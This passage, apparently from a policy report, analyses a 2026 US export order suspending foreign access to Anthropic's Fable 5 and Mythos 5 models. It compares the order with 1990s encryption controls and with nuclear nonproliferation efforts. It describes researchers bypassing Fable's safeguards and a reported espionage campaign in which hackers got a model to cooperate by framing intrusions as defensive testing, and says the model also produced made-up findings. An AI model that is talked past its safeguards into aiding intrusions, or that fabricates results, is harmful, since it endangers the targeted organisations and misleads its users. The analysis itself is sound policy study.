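Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, sometimes before publishing a broader rule. No earlier letter had covered all foreigners. BIS can send these letters without consulting the other departments that review licence applications. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that those departments had not reviewed this one (S&P Global, 2026).

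The letter gave two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. The 2018 Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An existing regulation also lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm knows of no precedent for using these powers against all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

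For foreigners inside the United States, the order depended on the deemed-export rule, which applies only if a company releases controlled technology to them. But someone who uses Fable 5 never receives the model and only sends questions over the internet and gets answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely was not an export.

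The government could reply that answers can leak technology through distillation. The essay in the *Harvard Law Review* points out that engineers can also partly reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version, yet the deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a single answer might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop an item that export rules already cover. But the letter named no such item. Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. An American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew the order.

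### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Officials also complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's findings seriously. One called the controls a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*. Kessler later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon.

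The government had a better argument than the one in the letter. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's hacking capabilities. When officials learned that researchers had bypassed those safeguards within days of the launch, they could not know at first how much else the method would unlock.

Anthropic thought the method unlocked very little. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and previously known. Nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that would unlock many kinds of attack at once. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a law with a clear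 and transparent process.

Anthropic then repeated the Amazon tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration exploit, even its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others agreed with it. An outside researcher who had seen the findings said Amazon's staff had asked the model the same things "normal defenders" would, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the order.

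The tests suggest that this particular bypass posed little new danger, though they don't show that the next one would be equally harmless.

### What attackers lost

Attackers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days but could still use every other model, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which anyone could download. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which turned out to be about four months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Anthropic said it knew of no case in which a bypass of Fable 5 had led to harm. The order therefore mainly reduced the time attackers had to look for a universal jailbreak.

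The government may also have wanted to stop Chinese labs from training on the models' answers. *Dependence Day*, a paper on the website of the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, interprets the order as an extension of the chip controls, meant partly to prevent another surprise like DeepSeek's. But the order lasted 18 days, which was too short to prevent one. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the White House accused it of training the model on Fable's answers. If that is true, the lab presumably collected them in the three days before the order or the two weeks after it ended.

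Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Fable 5 passes all blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Other models could already do what Amazon's researchers had asked for, so the classifier probably inconvenienced programmers more than it hindered attackers.

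Anthropic's promises about future models may matter more. It said it would give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly and monitor incoming reports around the clock. It also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate how serious a bypass is. The criteria are how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have helped officials and the company settle their dispute in days. The order was not the only reason for these promises, since Anthropic had already been working with the government on testing for nearly two years.

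### What restrictions on accounts can stop

The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November shows why even a permanent ban on foreign users might not stop a determined state. The hackers used ordinary commercial accounts and got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as a test of an organisation's defences. The model then did tasks ranging from looking for weak points to sorting stolen data, while people stepped in only for a few decisions. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies.

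Only a few of the attempted intrusions succeeded. The model's output also included exaggerated and made-up findings, so the hackers had to check it. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's reporting on the misuse of its own product, and that nobody has independently verified the campaign's success.

A nationality rule binds the company that provides the model, but hackers who lied about what they were doing would also lie about their nationality. To enforce the rule, Anthropic would have to verify every user's identity, and a foreign agency could still buy or steal a verified user's account.

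Anthropic discovered the campaign through its own monitoring, which worked better than a nationality rule probably would have. The company keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. But restrictions could push users towards open-weight models, whose use no developer will monitor.

### What defenders lost

Users in allied countries lost the models without warning. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been about to join Project Glasswing when Anthropic told the agency it could no longer have access. South Korean officials had to work out how the order affected their own organisations' part in the programme (The Asia Business Daily, *Export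 Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*).

Some American defenders fared better. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos could still use Mythos Preview, the older model Anthropic had given to about 200 organisations. Approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks.

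None of these accounts includes an attack that the missing models would have prevented. Both models had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on them. Some businesses had already built them into their work, and their systems stopped mid-task, but they could switch to an older model.

For the EU, the delay lasted much longer than 18 days. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and by then Anthropic had given some partners the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, did not test Mythos 5.1 before release, though similar American bodies did. It is unclear how much the June order contributed to this, since the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic itself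 had declined to submit the model to the British institute.

Woodward and Rogoyski are more worried about what could happen later. They expect defenders to rely increasingly on the best models, and the order showed that the US government can withdraw those models within hours, even from allies. An allied country could then lose its best defensive tools while its attackers kept nearly equivalent ones, by using open-weight models or misusing other commercial ones. They accept that this danger lies mostly in the future, because most successful attacks still exploit basic failures such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

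### Whether a short pause is worth its cost

Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, accepts in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, and argues that it was not a deliberate move against Europe. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the order but concede that, if its safeguards failed, a model like Mythos could give an attacker real advantages over fragile financial systems and infrastructure.

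The argument for a pause is that officials have to act before they know how serious a bypass is. Let p be the chance that it is serious, L the damage it would then do if the model stayed online during the investigation, and C the cost of switching the model off. A pause that prevents the damage is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C. For example, a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion attack would justify a pause costing less than $100 million.

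But p changes as people investigate. On the first day, Anthropic said it had confirmed that GPT-5.5 and other models could do the same things. Government testers could probably have checked this within a few days. The argument therefore supports a brief pause for Fable 5 better than an 18-day one. It also gives little reason to cut off Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already vetted, or to keep it from allied governments' cyber agencies.

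Some of the harm also doesn't depend on how long the pause lasts, because allies that have seen a model become unavailable overnight have a reason to prepare for it to happen again. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, though an American ally, built its own system, Galileo.

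They want the US government to publish its criteria for restricting a model and to let allied cyber agencies and infrastructure operators keep access during a pause. The letter of 26 June shows that partial access is possible. If officials had drawn up a list of trusted users in advance, including allies, they could have withdrawn the models from the general public while losing much less of the models' defensive value.

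### Sovereign AI as a response

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney took the order as a warning against relying on a few American providers, according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). French President Macron said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. He used a G7 summit that week to explore access through "trusted partners", as Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports.

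Other politicians called for "sovereign AI", meaning models, computers and data under a country's own control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested that Europe pool its computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. This movement began before the order. On 3 June the European Commission had proposed a technology package that aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade, although it had not settled how to pay for it.

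Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that countries other than the United States and China can keep up with the best models. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs at least 130 megawatts of power, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about five megawatts. Many national projects also still depend on the United States. About 70 per cent of those in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

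They recommend cheaper measures, which would help to different degrees if the United States cut off access again.

| Measure | Estimated cost | Help during a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, plus the computers | A full replacement, if the country can keep up |
| Run open-weight models on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A weaker model stays available |
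| Adapt an open-weight model to a national language or field | Less than $10 million per model | Useful for public services, less so for cyber defence |
| Employ people to test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The country knows which substitutes are good enough |

A country that wants a fallback model should store the weights itself and regularly practise switching to it. Running such a model can take a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. The best fallback would often be Chinese, which creates another dependency. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on an analysis by the Peterson Institute for International Economics, warn that Beijing might restrict future models too, for example if someone used them against Chinese interests.

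Graylin and Rosenwasser see the rise of Chinese models as a reaction to such American restrictions, and note that these models now account for about 61 per cent of use among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The order may have strengthened this trend, but it came too late to have caused it, because Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter when Fortune (2026) reported on the market four days after the order.

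Woodward and Rogoyski think countries with little money should put basic security first. In their view, a pound spent protecting critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more safety today than a pound spent training a model.

### Rules on model access since June

The government's main framework is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. It sets up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it and help choose trusted partners for early access. The Anthropic order made it less clear how voluntary the process is. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part.

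OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without an export order. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises such unpredictable, case-by-case intervention. It also warns that keeping models from foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence countries need in a shared crisis.

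In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), technology policy analyst Martijn Rasser blames the lack of a standard way to evaluate risky models and the lack of remedies short of a shutdown. The November 2026 rule provided neither, since it dealt with rented chips and dropped the unenforced control on weights. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for the models that worry it, so that developers would know before a launch whether they might need a licence.

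## US encryption export controls in the 1990s

The US government controlled software exports long before its order on Anthropic's models. For decades it restricted exports of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. It lifted most of these restrictions in 2000, but they had left weaknesses in internet software that researchers were still finding 15 years later.

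### Why encryption counted as a munition

After the Second World War, armed forces and governments were almost the only customers for encryption, so the United States put it on its Munitions List alongside weapons. An exporter needed a State Department licence that named the buyer, and getting one could take months. Officials did not have to consider whether foreign companies already sold something equivalent, as they did for dual-use goods.

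Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe how business demand for encryption made it hard to separate military from civilian encryption. A government can use calibre to separate military guns from civilian ones, because hunters don't use artillery. But the same encryption can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer or a top-secret message.

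University researchers began publishing on encryption in the 1970s. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on their work but got only a proposal that researchers voluntarily show it their papers. Export rules gave the NSA more influence, because it advised the State Department on encryption and the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad.

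### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Mass-market programs could get quick export approval if they used one of two approved methods with a key of no more than 40 bits. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number.

A computer can simply try them all. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had requested, describes two public demonstrations. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a test message from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996 a student at MIT did the same in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. It tried about 830,000 keys per second, which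 gives the following times for trying every key:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time on the student's computer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | About 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^25 years |

A government with a thousand such computers could have tried every 56-bit key in under three years, but no realistic number of them could have tried every 128-bit key.

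The Council's expert panel found no technical reason for choosing 40 bits and thought the figure was probably a political compromise. The 40-bit limit didn't fully suit the NSA either. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment must select messages for recording within a fraction of a second. Encryption marks a message as interesting when few messages are encrypted, but when many are, even weak encryption fills the agency's disks with messages it can't sort.

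Officials made exceptions for users they wanted to protect. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for financial transactions, and American companies could usually get licences for their foreign subsidiaries.

Most other customers, including many Americans, got weaker products, although no law limited encryption inside the United States. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and Canada, but limited the version on its website to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Most of its American users had the downloaded version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with 40-bit encryption worldwide, and although American customers could install something stronger, the panel expected many wouldn't. Companies could have made separate domestic versions of all their products, but marketing and supporting two versions was expensive.

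The rules also hurt American companies abroad. One multinational told the panel that intruders had apparently copied documents and computer files at its office in China. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, which made it hard to get permission to export encryption there.

### What the delay achieved

Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread and reduce what they could intercept, but they wanted to delay this. Supporters of the export controls thought the controls were working, because few foreign businesses used encryption and much of the traffic agencies intercepted was still unencrypted.

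The panel, most of whose members had security clearances, agreed that the controls had a "nontrivial impact". American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales. Hardly any foreign company offered general-purpose software with encryption built in, and a US government study in January 1996 found none. Separate encryption programs existed, but they were inconvenient, so people used them less.

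How much of the delay came from the controls is unclear, since most Americans didn't use encryption either. The controls couldn't affect major powers, which designed their own encryption. They were more useful against smaller governments, companies and individuals that relied on commercial products. Outsiders can't judge how much valuable intelligence the controls produced, because the agencies keep the results secret.

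The panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and recommended looser controls. Diffie and Landau also opposed the controls, but think the controls held back the spread of encryption for 40 of their 50 years.

### How the controls failed

Foreign companies gradually filled the gap left by US export controls. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that development was spreading to more countries. Its survey counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016).

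Such counts include some poor products. Three years earlier, the National Research Council's panel read the brochures and manuals of foreign products and found a British one that accepted a single-character key. But American products weren't necessarily better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography took less than two hours to get into files protected by four of eight popular American programs.

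Free software was harder still to control. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called PGP, with keys much longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government didn't challenge the book, which had a strong claim to First Amendment protection, but it still asserted control over electronic copies. In 1994 officials had allowed a textbook containing encryption programs to be exported without a licence, but required one for a diskette with the same programs.

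Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his encryption code electronically. He won twice, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then changed its rules and asked the court to declare the case moot, so there was no final ruling. Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay credits court rulings and executive action with ending the controls, but without a final ruling, the courts contributed mostly by putting pressure on the government.

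The Clinton administration tried several compromises first. In 1993 it proposed an 80-bit encryption standard with a built-in way for the government to read messages, but few people wanted it. From 1997 companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems for recovering the keys. The administration dropped that condition in 1998, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption, which needed no more computing power.

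The US government also sought help from other countries. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to lift controls on mass-market encryption only for keys of up to 64 bits. This might have kept stronger products controlled in Europe too. But Europeans then learned more about Echelon, an American-led interception network, and many suspected it was used for commercial spying, which gave their governments a reason to want strong encryption.

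By 1999, a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. In September, Vice President Al Gore, who needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign, announced that the administration would change the rules itself. From January 2000, key length hardly mattered to whether a product could be exported. Companies could export retail products after a single government review, and people could post open-source encryption online if they notified the government. In June, the European Union announced that it was ending controls on exports among its members and to close partners, and in July the United States did much the same.

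According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government kept its power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

Diffie and Landau consider the internet the most obvious cause of the change. It made encryption necessary for businesses and software harder to contain. The armed forces also had reason to want looser rules, since they hoped to save money by buying ordinary commercial software and needed it to be secure.

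### Export-grade encryption in 2015

Browsers and websites use a protocol now called TLS to choose an encryption method at the start of each secure connection. In the 1990s, its designers included deliberately weak "export-grade" methods to comply with US rules. Many servers still accepted these methods in 2015, which people thought was harmless because modern browsers no longer requested them.

*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2015) describes an attack called FREAK that made browsers use export-grade encryption. The attack targets RSA, a method whose public key contains a large number, the product of two primes. Anyone who finds the primes can break the encryption. Export rules had limited this number to 512 bits, which is much weaker than it sounds because factoring the number is far faster than trying every possible key.

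An attacker positioned between the browser and the server changes the browser's request for ordinary RSA into one for export-grade RSA. The server replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should reject this key because it didn't ask for it, but a bug made Safari, Internet Explorer and several other browsers accept it. The attacker factors the key and can then read and alter the traffic. Researchers factored such keys within hours on rented computers. This cost about $100 per key, and many servers kept the same key for days, according to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016).

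Logjam followed two months later, and Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues describe it in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. It attacks the Diffie-Hellman method, in which the browser and server calculate a shared secret using a large prime number. This time the flaw was in TLS itself. The server signs its reply, but the signature doesn't cover which method it has chosen, so a browser can mistake an export-grade reply for a normal one. Most of the attacker's work depends only on the prime, so after a week of computing for one 512-bit prime, the team could break each connection that used it in about a minute. Of the vulnerable popular sites, 82 per cent used the same prime, which the Apache web server had included since 2005, five years after the rules changed.

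The FREAK paper estimates that more than 25 per cent of HTTPS servers, which handle secure web connections, still accepted export-grade RSA. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) published more detailed figures from their daily scans, shown here with those from the Logjam paper:

| Servers scanned in March 2015 | Accepted export-grade RSA (FREAK) | Accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman (Logjam) |
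|---|---|---|
| HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 4.9% |
| HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |

The Logjam paper also gives 3.4 per cent for the trusted servers, but 4.9 per cent fits its own server counts better.

These figures are the shares of servers that were exposed and don't measure how many attacks took place. A FREAK attack also needed a vulnerable browser. About 18 per cent of visits to the researchers' test page came from one, though the visitors weren't a representative sample. Many operators fixed the problem quickly once it was public. Among trusted servers, support for export-grade RSA fell to 6.5 per cent within a week and 1.8 per cent a year later.

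In March 2016 researchers announced a third attack, DROWN. It exploited an even older protocol, which had complied with the 40-bit export limit by sending all but 40 bits of the key unencrypted. One third of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable.

Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the export rules before engineers designed the protocol. The weak encryption methods existed because of those rules, but programmers and server operators also had 15 years to remove them.

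### How AI models compare with encryption software

Woodward and Rogoyski draw the usual lesson that export controls work poorly against software that people can copy at almost no cost. This lesson fits open-weight models well, because a single copy abroad is enough to make any number of others, as it was with PGP. Woodward and Rogoyski add that expertise also spreads, because researchers move to countries that offer better pay and better computers.

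Customers needed their own copy of an encryption program to use it, and Netscape couldn't take back a browser that someone had already downloaded. By contrast, the developer of a closed AI model can still cut its users off, as Anthropic did after the June 2026 order. This control lasts only while the model's weights stay secret and nobody else offers an equivalent.

AI models also take far more resources to create than encryption software. Zimmermann could write PGP himself using published methods, while a frontier model needs a well-funded company and many chips. A government therefore has fewer developers to watch, though it has little power over those in China.

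Running a large model also takes costly hardware. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs dozens of AI chips, so chip controls can limit how many copies a rival runs, at least until smaller models become as capable. There was no comparable way to limit the use of encryption, because PGP ran on an ordinary computer.

Encryption mainly protects its users, so delaying its spread left businesses and the public easier to spy on. But delaying the spread of AI models also holds back attackers, which can make the public safer if defenders keep their own access.

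Limits on a closed model are also easier to reverse than export-grade encryption was. Like Netscape's 40-bit browser, Fable 5 is a deliberately restricted version of a more capable product. But Anthropic can change the model's safeguards on its own servers, whereas the export-grade methods ended up in software that thousands of other organisations had to update.

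## Nuclear weapons: supplier controls and the Nunn-Lugar programme

Unlike PGP, which anyone with the source code could copy, a nuclear weapon requires material that is very hard to produce, so knowing how to make one isn't enough. Governments have used both export controls and capacity-building to keep this material from spreading. Since the 1970s, the countries that sell nuclear technology have restricted their exports. From 1991, the United States also paid the former Soviet republics to dismantle weapons and guard what remained.

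### The material a bomb needs

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves outwards. Each centrifuge raises it only slightly, so a plant connects many of them. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the radioactive waste.

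The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. About 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent contains that much uranium-235. Natural uranium is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, so if an enrichment plant leaves 0.3 per cent in its waste, each kilogram of product takes (90 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3), or about 218 kilograms, of natural uranium. One bomb therefore takes about six tonnes of natural uranium.

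Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and by the standard formula this bomb takes about 5,400. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, the European company Urenco's early centrifuges each produced one unit a year or less, while its best were approaching 100 by 2004. A country that wanted one bomb a year would need at least 5,400 of the early machines but only about 54 of the best.

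### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group works

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. Their association, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has 48 member governments (Reitmann, 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

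The Nuclear Suppliers Group has two control lists. One covers nuclear material and specially designed equipment, such as reactor parts and centrifuges. The buyer's government must promise not to use these items for nuclear explosives, to protect them physically, and to get the supplier's consent before passing on the most sensitive ones. A country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state must also let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities. The other list covers dual-use goods, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers, and exporters must judge whether the buyer is likely to misuse them.

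The rules are not legally binding, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. Members tell each other when they refuse to sell a dual-use item, to stop the buyer from trying one supplier after another. Another member considering the same sale then consults the one that refused.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not add its dual-use list until 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had used unlisted imports to build a secret weapons programme. The group was inactive between 1978 and 1991, although its guidelines stayed in place, according to its own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

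### Evidence that controls slowed weapons programmes

Gheorghe, a political scientist at Bilkent University, makes a detailed case for supplier controls in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). When many countries sell nuclear technology, a buyer can play them off against each other, as India did in the 1950s with Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union. Great powers can prevent this by cooperating to limit what every country sells. Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, while South Africa gave its weapons up.

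The timing fits her theory, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty also took effect in 1970, and the suppliers didn't meet for most of the 1980s. Her account of South Korea is better evidence because it shows how a particular programme lost its supplies. In the early 1970s South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada. US analysts thought it could have a bomb within ten years. The United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and threatened to cut off funding for reactors it had already sold to South Korea. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. By 1981 South Korea had abandoned its effort to get within reach of a bomb.

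The controls mattered here, but refusing to sell the plant would probably have done less if South Korea had not depended on the United States for reactors and money.

Hymans (2012) argues in *Botching the Bomb* that supplier controls only partly explain the worldwide slowdown in nuclear weapons projects. His later essay, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), compares 17 determined weapons projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded by 2013, and those three took about 17 years.

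Hymans mostly blames bad management, since many later projects were in countries where political leaders could easily overrule their scientists. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium. Controls were still weak then, and foreign intelligence services did not know how large the programme was, so Hymans doubts that export bans explain the failure. But he also says that Iraq had come to depend on unreliable foreign suppliers. Export controls are most likely to hurt badly run projects that can't make their own parts.

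### The Khan network and home-made centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco and took centrifuge designs with him when he left Europe in 1975. He then set up a network that bought parts from European companies and helped Pakistan produce uranium for its weapons. From the late 1980s the network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to Libya and North Korea. In 1990 it offered to help Iraq.

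The network had parts made in Malaysia and shipped goods through Dubai, both outside the suppliers' group. Braun and Chyba call such trade between developing countries "second-tier proliferation" and consider it a strong challenge to controls that depend on the traditional suppliers. Intelligence work rather than export licensing exposed the Libyan deal. In October 2003 the United States and its allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

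Better access did not always produce a usable capability. Iran built an enrichment industry from Khan's designs, but Libya never built a working plant from the parts it bought.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could build a simple 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export rules could cover. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with resources that many or most of today's developing countries could probably match.

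Enrichment plants had also become much smaller and cheaper. One early plant used almost three times as much electricity as Detroit, but a centrifuge plant able to make one bomb a year could fit in a school cafeteria, run on a diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million in 2014 (Kemp, quoted in Milan, 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*).

US officials had partly foreseen this. By 1960 they expected secrecy to protect only the latest centrifuge advances, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, so they also recommended inspections and controls on the uranium trade.

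Kemp's evidence is about which countries can enrich uranium, and having that ability does not mean a country will build a bomb. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not go on to build nuclear weapons. Kemp thinks most countries refrain because they value their ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation, and because many see nuclear weapons as illegitimate. He would put more effort into reducing the reasons for wanting a bomb, while keeping the controls. They still limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and other ways to make bomb material, and they hinder badly organised programmes such as Libya's.

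### What Nunn-Lugar paid for

Supplier controls were little help when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, because the dangerous material already existed. Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had nuclear weapons on their territory, and the guards and scientists often went unpaid. In December 1991, Congress approved a plan by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to spend up to $400 million from the defence budget on the problem. The resulting programme is officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction.

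The Nunn-Lugar programme paid for secure railway wagons and containers to move warheads, and for equipment to cut up missiles, bombers and submarines. It installed fences, sensors and computerised inventories at storage sites, and helped fund civilian research by former weapons scientists. The Energy Department ran a related programme to protect uranium and plutonium at laboratories and factories. The Pentagon's part cost around $400 million a year, or a little over $8 billion in its first two decades.

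By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia. In a separate operation in 1994, the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20 bombs, out of Kazakhstan. By 2012, Lugar's office credited the programme with deactivating more than 7,600 strategic warheads, destroying about 900 intercontinental missiles and improving security at 24 weapons storage sites.

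A warhead counts as deactivated once it has come off its missile or bomber, whether or not it has been dismantled. Russia dismantled warheads itself, without American observers, and could keep some in storage. It had also agreed to large cuts in a 1991 arms treaty, so it would have retired some of these weapons anyway, though probably more slowly. The removals from the other three countries are stronger evidence of the programme's effect, since they left three fewer states with nuclear weapons on their soil. But those removals also took diplomacy, including security assurances to Ukraine that Russia later violated.

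### Thefts and attacks prevented

Nobody knows how many thefts the programme prevented, but the danger was real. In 1992 an employee at a Russian nuclear plant stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months, in amounts small enough to pass as normal production losses. The United States later funded radiation detectors and more accurate inventories, which were well suited to catching this kind of theft.

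Police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1994, while seizures in Georgia in 2003, 2006 and 2010 each involved less than 200 grams. Better security would explain the smaller amounts, but police find only some of the stolen material, and the uranium seized later may have left Russian sites before the new equipment arrived. Any improvement in security could also be partly due to Russia's economic recovery, which allowed it to pay its guards again.

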